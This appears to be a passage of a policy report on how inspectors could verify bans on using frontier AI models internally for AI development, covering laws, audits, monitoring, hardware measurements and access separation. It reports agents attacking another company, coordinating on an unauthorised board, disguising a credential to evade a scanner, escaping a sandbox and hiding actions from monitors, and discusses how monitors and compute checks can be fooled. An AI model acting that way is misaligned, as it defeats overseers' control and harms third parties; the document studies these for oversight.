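Kwon and Casper find other gaps in both laws. A developer must review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". A laboratory might start with a few test sessions in January and depend on the model by March without ever making a decision that triggers the review. The developer also judges for itself when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. Regulators receive summaries without the underlying data and have no independent way to check them.

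European rules come closer to covering the purpose of internal use. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show how they comply with the AI Act. Measure 7.1 of the code, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires a company's report on a model to cover the model's past and expected uses, including any part it plays in developing, overseeing or evaluating models. A company reporting honestly would have to disclose that its agents clean training data, but not how often they do it.

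Kwon and Casper note that these detailed reports are due when a company places a model on the market. For a model used only inside the company, regulators mostly get a high-level description of the company's safety processes. Anthropic's 14-day wait begins when training ends, which may be weeks before release, so a report that arrived with the release could come too late to help anyone check the wait while it lasted.

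How far the AI Act applies inside a laboratory is open to dispute. The Act covers an AI system that a company puts into service for its "own use", which sounds like internal deployment. But the article that brings general-purpose models under the Act refers only to placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that the Act can still cover internal models through Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most internal models would qualify, since staff connect them to code, tools and computing clusters. A company could answer that recitals help interpret a law but can't add duties to it.

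The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that improving a commercial model is product research and shouldn't qualify. That seems right, but these boundaries are still untested.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act reached Congress on 29 September 2025 and was still a proposal when Kwon and Casper wrote. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model parameters. That is much stronger than requiring a quarterly summary, but officials would have to know whom to ask, and they would have little reason to ask about a model that nobody outside the company has seen. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would also apply only once a model left the developer's custody, so a company could use a powerful model internally for years without triggering it.

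Legislators could improve all these laws by requiring companies to report how much internal computing they use for each purpose. This should add little expense, because companies probably already track their computing closely to control costs. Chan and colleagues include the distribution of computing among the figures that governments should collect in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry totals. A year of such reports would supply the baseline that Sarma and colleagues found missing and that a later quota or ban would need.

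### What outsiders have been shown

METR has seen more of a laboratory's internal records than any regulator is known to have seen. It worked on Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and had access to staff, the results of unreleased models, and information on training and computing. According to Infobae, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions.

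Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The arrangement resembles managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention, except that the reviewers read the secrets, which were withheld only from the public. It would suit an inspectorate fairly well, since an inspector needs to read a transcript but not to publish it, though everyone else would have to trust her. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, but the companies give it access and free use of their models, and it needs their goodwill to be let in again. An inspectorate with a legal right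 of entry would not need that goodwill.

METR read both the public and the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This shows the value of seeing both versions of a record, but METR was studying the speed of progress, so its review doesn't show that an outsider could establish what each session was for. In its review of the February risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. For that review, Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*.

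Outsiders have also tested the systems that monitor agents. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. In October METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. That exercise also found new weaknesses.

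Anthropic's monitoring gives an idea of how much there is to read. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked over 21,000 actions, about one in 47,000. Another system reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automatic review. About 50 of those reach a person.

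Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. An inspector who read one every five minutes would get through 480 in a 40-hour week. That is nearly ten times as many as Anthropic sends to people, but fewer than one in 100,000 of the total. The inspector would need software to choose which transcripts to read, and the best software for that might well be the laboratory's own model.

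The monitors are also designed to catch agents that misbehave, rather than forbidden uses, and the agent that removed the duplicate pages did exactly what the researcher asked. The laboratory could add a check for forbidden purposes, but that check would have the same difficulties as Fable's filter.

### A week to recognise its own agents

Records are of little use if nobody reads them in time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.

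OpenAI had strong reasons to find the culprits quickly and could search its own systems without anyone's permission. An inspector would start out knowing less about those systems and would usually have no victim to tell her that something had happened.

METR published its own investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration on 26 August, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. So an outside team could reconstruct much of the agents' activity within weeks, once it knew which agents to examine and the laboratory had given it access.

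Embedded evaluators are meant to shorten that delay because they already work inside the laboratory. Amodei proposed them in his essay of 12 September and named METR as a good candidate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported giving evaluators employee-like access. Five days later Anthropic repeated that it would bring in people from several organisations and give them access to its processes, systems and data comparable to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

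McCandlish wrote on 5 November that METR's long review had begun well before Anthropic's commitment and was separate from it. He was still describing the evaluators as something Anthropic had promised, and he named none who had begun work.

The promise is also open to interpretation, because employees have different levels of access. The head of training can open the next model's training code, but a payroll clerk can't. To check a ban on AI development, an evaluator would need at least the same access as the people whose work she was checking, and the right to see records that most of them never see, such as logins and bills.

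### Are these all the records?

An inspector can read every transcript she is given and still not know whether any are missing. METR could notice one missing survey answer because a survey goes to a known number of people, but there is no known total of agent sessions to check against. Even Anthropic's figure of 30,000 agents covers only its most-used platform, which implies that there are others.

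Differing model names also make the records harder to check. METR's report calls three unreleased systems Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and METR understood that Anthropic uses different codenames internally, according to The Indian Express. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but an inspector who searched the job records for "Model 3" would find nothing, and she couldn't easily tell a model the laboratory had renamed from one it had left out of the records.

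She can test for gaps by comparing records that different people keep for different reasons. If the platform numbers its sessions in order, a deleted session leaves a gap in the numbering. If the transcripts for March add up to 9.4 billion tokens and the meter counted 10 billion, 600 million tokens are missing from the transcripts. Every training job should also be traceable to the person or session that started it. A broken logging system could produce any of these gaps, so the laboratory should have a chance to explain them.

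Such comparisons would probably catch a researcher who deleted her own transcript, because she is unlikely to control the login records, the code history and the accounts as well. They would work less well against the laboratory itself, which runs all these systems and could leave the same project out of each. The inspector would then need evidence from another source, such as a cloud company's bill or an employee willing to talk.

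An embedded evaluator could search the systems directly instead of waiting for files, but only the systems she knew about. Before July, OpenAI would probably have left the agents' message board off any list of its communication channels. If a laboratory left a whole computing cluster off the list, the cluster's logins, transcripts, jobs and bills could all be missing, and the remaining records would still agree with one another. To find the cluster, she would need another way to count the laboratory's chips and see what they were doing.

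## Can hardware measurements show what a model is used for?

Every calculation on a chip uses electricity, so an inspector with her own sensors can learn something about a laboratory's computing even if its records are false. She can tell fairly reliably whether a chip is training a model or running one. She can learn less about which model the chip is using, and almost nothing about the purpose of the work, which is what an end-use restriction depends on. Sensors are more useful for testing whether the laboratory's records are complete.

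Power readings could also help her find a computing cluster that the laboratory left off its list. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts. The electricity company would see a load of that size, but other large customers use as much, so the load alone doesn't show that the building contains AI chips. Electricity bills are more useful for a site she already knows about. If the site draws 30 megawatts but its declared chips and cooling need only 20, she has a reason to visit.

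### Is the chip training a model or running one?

Workload classification means inferring what kind of computing a chip is doing from measurements of the chip. It works because training includes steps that inference lacks. Both include a forward pass, in which the model processes an input from its first layer to its last. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, and then an update of the parameters. During the update, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its power draw dips briefly. A researcher can record many labelled examples and fit a classifier to recognise such patterns.

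For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of the current while the chip ran 17 open AI models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data.

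In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already report instead of an outside probe. They sampled nine of these, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Across nine types of chip, their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. But the readings pass through the laboratory's own software, so the laboratory could forge them unless the hardware is tamper-resistant. An outside probe avoids that problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

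Both studies also tested training that an operator had disguised as other work, and some of the disguises made it harder to detect. Those that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by more than a quarter. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated workload classification as ready to use where the operator cooperates, but not yet where the operator is trying to cheat. That rating dates from April, before either study appeared, and still seems fair.

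Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also made errors on honest work, labelling about 3 percent of non-training computing as training. At that rate, an inspector who classified each 30-second interval separately would get 88 wrong labels a day for a chip that never trained anything.

Training and inference differ even more in the traffic between chips than in power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates this traffic for a model of 405 billion parameters spread over groups of 128 chips. In ordinary training, each group has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second, because the groups keep sharing their changes to the parameters. In inference, each group needs only about 85 kilobytes a second of text, roughly 1.5 million times less. Training methods that share changes less often and compress them could reduce the ratio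 to about 150, by the same estimates.

Measuring traffic between groups of chips would reveal a large training run but could miss a research experiment. The researcher who had an agent remove duplicate web pages needed 64 chips, which fit inside one group.

### Recording the permitted work first

The signature check needs only examples of permitted work, while a classifier needs examples of forbidden work, including any disguises the inspector has thought of. As Scher and Thiergart describe the check, the laboratory runs its usual permitted workloads while an inspector with temporary access to the code confirms what the workloads are and records measurements such as power draw and network activity. Later she monitors only the measurements, and asks to see the code again if they differ from her recordings.

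In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested the idea in November with a probe on one H200 running a small, 168-million-parameter language model. The 23.4 hours of recordings covered idle time, the model reading prompts and generating text, and training, both open and disguised in several ways.

A program learned the normal patterns of current from examples of permitted work (idling, reading and generating), with no examples of training. It then scored five-second stretches of current, one starting every second, by how much they differed from the permitted work. It raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches scored above a threshold.

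On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting five seconds to four minutes among declared text generation. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recording did not cut short, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of these episodes began. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is weak evidence that false alarms are rare when the chip is in use, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The alarm came during the idle time. The monitor raised none during the declared text generation, but that lasted less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out a true rate of six alarms an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 alarms an hour in a data centre of 10,000 chips.

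The check also depends on a good reference, the set of recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor signaled an alarm during 99.97 percent of the idle time that followed. That failure is easy to notice, but a corrupted reference is more dangerous. If the laboratory secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training and still raise no alarm on declared work.

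An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one test, the monitor had learned only what text generation looks like, but the recordings used to set its alarm threshold also included idle time. Idle time looked so unusual that it pushed the threshold up, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes while raising no false alarms.

An inspector can test for this by having the chip do training that she knows about. The working monitor flagged all such training, and the one with the mistaken threshold flagged 0.17 percent. But a monitor with a corrupted reference can pass this test and still miss training that looks more like the permitted work, so the inspector needs to control what runs while she makes the reference.

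The method would be much harder to use in a large laboratory. With a reference recorded on a single day, it flagged 29 percent of the same text generation on other days, so an inspector would have to record the reference over several sessions. Kimpson tested one small model with three kinds of declared work, while a laboratory's researchers run something new most days. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, extends the idea to a whole data centre, but only with simulated power use.

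A more basic problem for an end-use restriction is that the monitor detects only undeclared work. An alarm may therefore come from work that is neither training nor forbidden. Worse, the monitor can miss forbidden work. The ban still allows people to train the next model, so the laboratory would declare training as permitted work, along with agent sessions for its payroll staff and product engineers. A forbidden session looks like the permitted ones in the reference, so it doesn't trigger an alarm.

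### Which model, and for what purpose?

To check a top-model ban, an inspector has to know which model is running. Hardware measurements can help when the models have different structures. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers recovered a neural network's structure from a chip's physical emissions. But two versions of a model can have the same structure and differ only in their parameters, and the chip then does the same series of operations for both.

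Comparing the parameters themselves is a better test. Secure hardware can calculate a hash of the parameters, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them, and the inspector can compare it with the banned model's hash. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought such a check might take one to four years to develop. It would show which model was running on the chips it covered.

Hardware measurements would not establish what the model was being used for. Scher and Thiergart point out that a model answering questions about sports looks much like the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. The engineer's session on the payroll export would likewise look much like the session on the crashing training run. The amount of computing depends mainly on the size of the model and the length of the text, and hardly at all on what the text means, so a thousand tokens about payroll take about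 as many operations as a thousand tokens about training data.

The content a model processes leaves faint traces. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy a chip uses for one operation can nearly double depending on the numbers it is multiplying. Some models also send different pieces of text through different parts of their network, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that reconstructed users' text from the route it took.

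A sufficiently detailed measurement might reveal what a session was about, but only by revealing what the user wrote. The laboratory would then lose the main benefit of hardware measurements, which is that an inspector can take them without seeing its secrets. Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as protecting privacy for this reason. If the laboratory must expose the text anyway, showing the inspector the transcript is simpler. Even the text may not expose a disguised request, such as the question about sorting a list.

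### Does the logged use account for the computing?

Hardware measurements can still help to show whether any of the laboratory's records are missing, which the records alone can't show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking that a data centre's declared uses are accurate and together account for all the computing its chips did. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. It works like a shop's stocktake, in which the manager compares the goods that left the shelves with the receipts.

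The table shows such a balance for one month. The number of chips, their top speed, their utilisation (the share of that speed they reach), the size of the error and the operations per token are all assumptions.

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 |
| Top speed of each chip | 10^15 operations a second |
| Average utilisation | 20 percent |
| Length of the period | 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds |
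| Operations done | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| Error of 5 percent | 2.6 × 10^23 operations |
| Operations per token | 2 × 10^11 |
| Tokens that fit inside the error | 1.3 trillion |
| Sessions of a million tokens that fit inside it | 1.3 million |

If the inspector can measure the month's computing only to within 5 percent, the laboratory could leave 1.3 million long agent sessions out of its logs without creating a detectable discrepancy. A breach that mattered could be far smaller. If 200 researchers each ran 20 such sessions a day, they would run 120,000 in 30 days, using less than half a percent of the month's computing. The measurement would have to be more than ten times as accurate to reveal them.

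The balance would catch some large breaches. If the laboratory used the model to write three trillion tokens of training data, that alone would take nearly 12 percent of the month's computing, and the laboratory could not easily leave it out. The balance therefore suits a rule against bulk uses, such as generating synthetic data, better than a rule against helping researchers.

The estimate is rough, and what it leaves out could move the answer either way:

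- The figure of 2 × 10^11 operations fits a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at about two operations per parameter. For a model five times as large, only about 260,000 sessions would fit inside the error.
- Long sessions cost extra computing, because the model has to relate each new token to everything before it. On the other hand, an agent that reads the same files repeatedly can reuse earlier calculations, which lets more sessions fit.
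- The estimate covers only the model's own reading and writing. If a session starts a training experiment, the experiment needs computing too, and would be harder to leave out of the books.
- Chips often repeat work during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run that needs 10^25 operations on paper takes 1.5 × 10^25 in practice. An inspector who didn't allow for this could mistake honest training for hidden use, and a laboratory could blame it for a gap that had another cause.
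- The balance covers only the chips she knows about, so it misses a hidden cluster or a model that the laboratory rents from a rival.

### Is a 5 percent error realistic?

Keeping the error to 5 percent would be hard. An inspector who estimates utilisation at 20 percent when it is actually 21 percent has already made an error of that size.

A power meter would not give the inspector that accuracy. It measures energy, which she has to convert into operations, and the energy per operation varies. Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for a 16-bit number format common in AI. If a chip used 80 joules on computing, it might have done anywhere from 37 trillion to 73 trillion operations. She also has to subtract the energy the chip uses when it isn't computing, which varies as well.

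Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computing such readings would not rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed. They made their measurements on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. With only a power meter and confirmation of the number format, the share was between 0.41 and 1.16. The lower figure is the share they hid with a schedule they ran. The upper figure is a theoretical limit that perhaps no schedule can reach. It exceeds 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work.

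The limit fell to 0.059 only when the inspector re-ran the declared work on her own hardware and knew how fast the laboratory's chip was running, which no inspector can yet observe reliably. Kimpson and colleagues also assumed that each hidden operation used at least as much energy as an operation in the two examples of realistic AI work they had measured.

The limit of 0.059 is a share of the chip's capacity, while the 5 percent in the table is a share of the work done, so the two can't be compared directly. For a chip running at 20 percent of its capacity, the formula gives a limit of about 0.044 of capacity, which is 22 percent of the work done. In the worked example, 5.7 million sessions would fit within that limit. These figures come from a laboratory test of single chips, whereas a data centre has thousands of chips that share power supplies and cooling.

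Counting the operations directly would be more accurate. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software that the laboratory controls can access them. A tamper-resistant counter would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate that Ansari cites, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have one. If a law were passed in 2027, reliable counters might therefore not be available to enforce it until the 2030s.

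### Re-running a sample of sessions

An inspector can also check that the logs are accurate by repeating some of the work. She picks a logged session at random and gives the same model the same instructions and the recorded results from its tools. If the log is accurate, the model should produce the same output. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the laboratory has to record the settings that determined those choices. Small rounding differences can still change some words, and Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control these differences.

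Re-running a sample of sessions would take little computing. If all the computing in the worked example were used for sessions of a million tokens, there would be about 26 million sessions in the month. Re-running one in a thousand would take 0.1 percent of the computing, or ten of the 10,000 chips. How many she should re-run depends on what chance she needs of catching a breach.

The difficult part is finding somewhere to run the tests. The inspector needs the model's parameters, which the laboratory won't let out of the building. The laboratory must also be unable to interfere with the tests. For checks between countries, Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that both sides trust. Inside one laboratory, a small locked cluster that neither side can alter alone might be enough.

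Re-running a logged session would expose an invented transcript. If the laboratory replaced a session about training code with a fake one about payroll, the model would be unlikely to reproduce the logged output unless somebody had run the payroll session. Re-running could also show which model wrote an answer. If the log named the permitted older model but the newest one had written the answer, the older model would give a different answer when re-run.

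Re-running a sample of transcripts wouldn't expose a missing one. A laboratory could log a million real payroll sessions, leave out a thousand forbidden ones and still pass every test on the sample. Only the balance could reveal the omission, and a thousand sessions are far too few to show up in it. A successful re-run confirms that a transcript is genuine, but somebody still has to read it to judge whether the session was permitted.

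### Matching sessions to experiments

The inspector can use the timing of training experiments to choose which sessions to read. When an agent starts an experiment, a group of chips goes from idle to busy within moments of its command. Scher and Thiergart note that many chips starting or stopping together can cause a visible jump in power draw. Such jumps reached tens of megawatts while Meta was training Llama 3.1.

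The experiment on duplicate web pages would be much harder to see. At about one kilowatt per chip, 64 chips add 64 kilowatts to a site that draws 10 megawatts, so the inspector would need sensors close to the chips as well as at the main supply. These sensors would record start times that the laboratory could not edit, and she could compare them with the command times in the transcripts.

A single match between an agent's commands and the start of an experiment is very weak evidence. Suppose each agent sends commands during 5 percent of the minutes in a day, and 30,000 agents are running, as on Anthropic's main platform in August. About 1,500 agents will be sending commands by chance when any experiment starts. But if four experiments belong to the same project, the chance that a given unrelated agent was sending commands at the start of all four is 0.05^4, or one in 160,000. The inspector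 would probably find no unrelated agent that matched all four, so any agent that did would be worth investigating. The real odds would be less clear-cut, because agents and experiments are both busiest when people are at work.

The laboratory's job records should show the same link more directly, by listing the session that started each experiment. Timing is most useful when that entry is missing or false. It doesn't reveal the link when the agent only writes the code and a researcher starts the experiment later, although the task clause forbids that use of the model too.

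## Could the model be kept away from research systems instead?

An agent that can't reach a research cluster can't start experiments there, so a laboratory could enforce the ban partly by cutting the connection. The rule would then limit who may open the model, which systems it may reach or which requests it may answer. An inspector can check these limits without asking why anyone used the model. But such a rule is cruder, since it blocks some harmless work and allows some work that the ban is meant to prevent.

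### Serving the model only to staff outside research

To keep the model away from research staff, the laboratory lists everyone who works on research, training, data or evaluations. All requests to the model go through a single gateway, which checks the account behind each one and rejects those from anyone on the list. Payroll clerks, lawyers and product engineers can still use the model. The laboratory also secures the parameters so that nobody can run a private copy. Programs need accounts too, each with a named owner.

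Stix and colleagues recommend internal policies that set out who may use an advanced model and on what conditions, with tiers of access based on need and possibly security clearance. Charnock and colleagues want laboratories to disclose roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are. They concede that outsiders can't easily verify these disclosures without access to the company's systems.

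An inspector would use a program to compare the payroll department's list of research staff with the accounts that the gateway accepts, checking every employee rather than a sample. She would then watch some researchers try to log in. Passing these checks would prove that the gateway refuses the people whom the laboratory calls researchers. People could still get around the restriction, for example by renaming a research team or asking a colleague with access to use the model for them.

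If the company sells the model, a researcher can also use it through a personal subscription at home, which the staff gateway will not record. The laboratory could compare its customers' names with its staff list, but that would miss a subscription in a spouse's name.

Staff separation suits a temporary ban because the laboratory can give the researchers access when the ban ends. Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic spent 24 hours testing whether an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, behaved as intended before opening it widely to staff.

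### Running the model where it can't reach research

Separation by system lets a researcher use the model but keeps the model away from her work. The laboratory would take four steps:

1. List the systems to protect, including the next model's training code, data and checkpoints, and the software that starts jobs on research clusters.
2. Move the model to a separate network with only the tools that permitted work needs, such as the payroll database and the phone app's code.
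3. Remove shared storage, shared passwords and every other connection between the two networks.
4. Send anything that must cross, such as a code library that both sides use, through a reviewer who records the transfer.

To test the barrier, an inspector could hide a harmless marked file among the training code and tell an agent on the model's network to fetch it by any means. The result depends heavily on which agent is used and how long it is given. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked for an hour before it found a hole in its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Earlier models had given up. A half-hour test, or a test with an older model, would have missed the hole.

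OpenAI later used its strongest models to attack its own barriers, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Researchers helped them by providing code and hints, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), which adds that the rebuilt environment still has the outside connections it needs to operate.

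If the agent fails to fetch the file, the inspector knows that it found no route from that starting point in the time it had. But an administrator could open a connection the next morning, so the inspector would also need a record of network changes that the laboratory can't edit.

The barrier also can't keep the model out of the research cluster if the laboratory makes its next model by training the present one further, because the cluster then has to hold a copy of the present model. During reinforcement learning, that copy may also run there with tools. The inspector therefore has to establish that the copies in the cluster are only being trained or tested, and that none of them answers requests from staff. She can't establish this just by searching the cluster for the model's parameters.

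Existing security measures may work against keeping the model away from research systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments. This makes theft harder, but it can put the model and the research inside the same restricted environment.

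### Giving staff a version that declines

The laboratory could instead give all its staff a version of the model that refuses to do AI development. It would list the forbidden tasks, train the model to decline them or add a filter, and pass refused requests to an older model, as Anthropic does for customers of Fable 5. It would keep the unrestricted version locked up, perhaps requiring two people from different departments to unlock it together.

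The inspector would bring 500 forbidden requests that the laboratory had never seen, along with some permitted ones to check for needless refusals. If the model declined all 500, she could be 95 percent confident that it would answer fewer than about 0.6 percent of similar requests (three divided by 500). If the laboratory's staff sent half a million such requests, the model could still answer 3,000 of them. She would also learn little about how it handles disguised requests, such as the question about sorting a list.

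This design is weaker inside a laboratory than outside because the people it restricts know how to train models. If they can copy the parameters, they can train the copy to stop refusing. Passing a refusal test is therefore only meaningful if the inspector has also checked that the original parameters are protected from copying and confirmed which version staff are using.

The refusals should be visible, because a laboratory's own engineer could lose days to an answer that was made worse without notice. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reports that at the end of November outside developers were still accusing Anthropic of interfering with competing AI projects.

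Separating the model by system is the best of these designs, because it stops agents from running experiments no matter who instructs them. Separating it by staff as well is easy to add. A version of the model that declines AI development work would mainly help product engineers who have to work close to training code.

### Can a laboratory take a model away from its own staff?

OpenAI has done so several times. Its July account describes a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. A few staff were using it under monitoring when it began to get around its restrictions. In one case, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them while its program was running.

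OpenAI paused all internal use of this model. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

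The table covers this pause and three later ones, but only as far as they restricted the use of models inside the company.

| Pause in 2026 | What OpenAI restricted | How long | Who judged it safe to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model, before July | All internal use of that model | OpenAI gave no length; limited access had been back for several weeks by 20 July | OpenAI |
| After the Hugging Face attack, July | Frontier models in research clusters, if they could run code or use internet tools | A limited way to run code returned "fairly quickly"; other work returned case by case | OpenAI |
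| Astra, from 7 August | Internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls | Much of it was still on hold on 18 August | OpenAI |
| After the incident of 20 September | Tool use by the most capable models, as well as training and evaluation | 11 days, until 1 October | OpenAI |

The July restriction on research clusters comes closest to separation by system. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. An end-use restriction would need the same kind of review, but to decide what each workload was for. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that OpenAI also sorted Astra's work by security. A researcher could keep using Astra to improve its successor if her environment met the new standard.

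Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as defining tool use broadly for the September pause and promising to validate the repair and attack the system again before resuming. METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring during an exercise at OpenAI earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

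There is good evidence that a laboratory can withdraw a model, but almost all of it comes from the laboratory itself. OpenAI published its reassuring July account on the same day it concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The account is consistent with that conclusion, because it covered staff use of one model and the attack came from a test environment. But OpenAI admitted in August that it had not been monitoring all its tool-using runs. An inspector who checked only the staff's access would have missed the agents behind the attack. Mathur reports that the law Amodei proposes would let regulators block internal deployment themselves.

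### What banks did about the Volcker Rule

American banking has a precedent for banning a purpose inside a single firm. The Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, forbids banks from trading for their own profit (proprietary trading) but lets them make markets, which means standing ready to buy from clients and sell to them.

The same trade can serve either purpose. Suppose a bank buys $40 million of a company's bonds from a pension fund. The bank is making a market if it plans to sell them to other clients that week, but it is betting with its own money if a trader keeps them because she expects the price to rise.

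Some of the separation was easy. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley closed or spun off trading desks that served no clients, even before five federal agencies issued the detailed regulations in December 2013. It was harder to separate out bets made inside desks that also served clients. Under the regulations, a market-making desk should hold no more than clients could reasonably be expected to want in the near term.

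Banks with large trading operations had to calculate seven measurements for each desk every trading day and report them to supervisors. These included how long the desk had held its positions, how much of its trading was with customers, and whether its profits came from new trades or from price changes in what it already held. Supervisors would question a desk that seldom dealt with customers and made most of its money from rising prices.

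Banks also needed compliance programmes, with limits for each desk, staff training and independent testing. Traders' pay could not reward forbidden bets. In April 2017 the Federal Reserve fined Deutsche Bank $19.7 million for gaps in its programme. The regulator did not have to prove a forbidden use, as with the unverified rating in export checks.

The agencies simplified the regulations in 2019. They now presume that a desk is serving clients if it stays within limits the bank itself sets to match expected demand, though supervisors can challenge this. They also presume that banks with less than $1 billion in trading assets and liabilities comply. The changes replaced the ratio of customer trades with raw trading volumes, and dropped a presumption that positions held for under 60 days were short-term trading.

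Studies suggest that the Volcker Rule changed banks' behaviour. *Banks as Regulated Traders* (Falato, Iercosan and Zikes, 2019) found that American banks had large exposures to stock-market risk before the rule and cut them afterwards. But *The Volcker Rule and Corporate Bond Market Making in Times of Stress* (Bao, O'Hara and Zhou, 2018) found that newly downgraded bonds became harder to trade, because banks under the rule did less market-making and other dealers only partly replaced them. Neither study could measure how many forbidden bets banks still made.

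A laboratory could report similar figures for each team, such as the tokens it used, the systems its sessions opened and the share of its output that ended up in a product. But bank supervisors have better evidence to check, because a trade has a price, a date and another party with its own record, while an agent session may leave records only inside the laboratory. A laboratory that set its own limits could also make the product team's allowance high enough to hide the training team's use.

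### How much can a person carry?

The main weakness of any separation is that a person can read the model's answer on one system and use it on another. A researcher could ask the model on the permitted network how to schedule a training run, then type the answer into the research system herself. The research system's records would show the work as hers.

A model can pass on a useful research idea even if its post is visible only briefly. The model that spent an hour escaping its sandbox did so to publish a result on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It had been competing to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other competitors had already read it. Six successive record entries, which went from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cited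 the idea, though they may have contained other improvements. An Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, also read the post and used the method.

People relaying questions and answers can't match the volume of work that agents do. If 600 researchers each spent eight hours a day taking questions to the model and bringing back answers, the total would be 4,800 hours a day. The 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main platform in August amounted to 720,000 agent-hours a day, 150 times as many.

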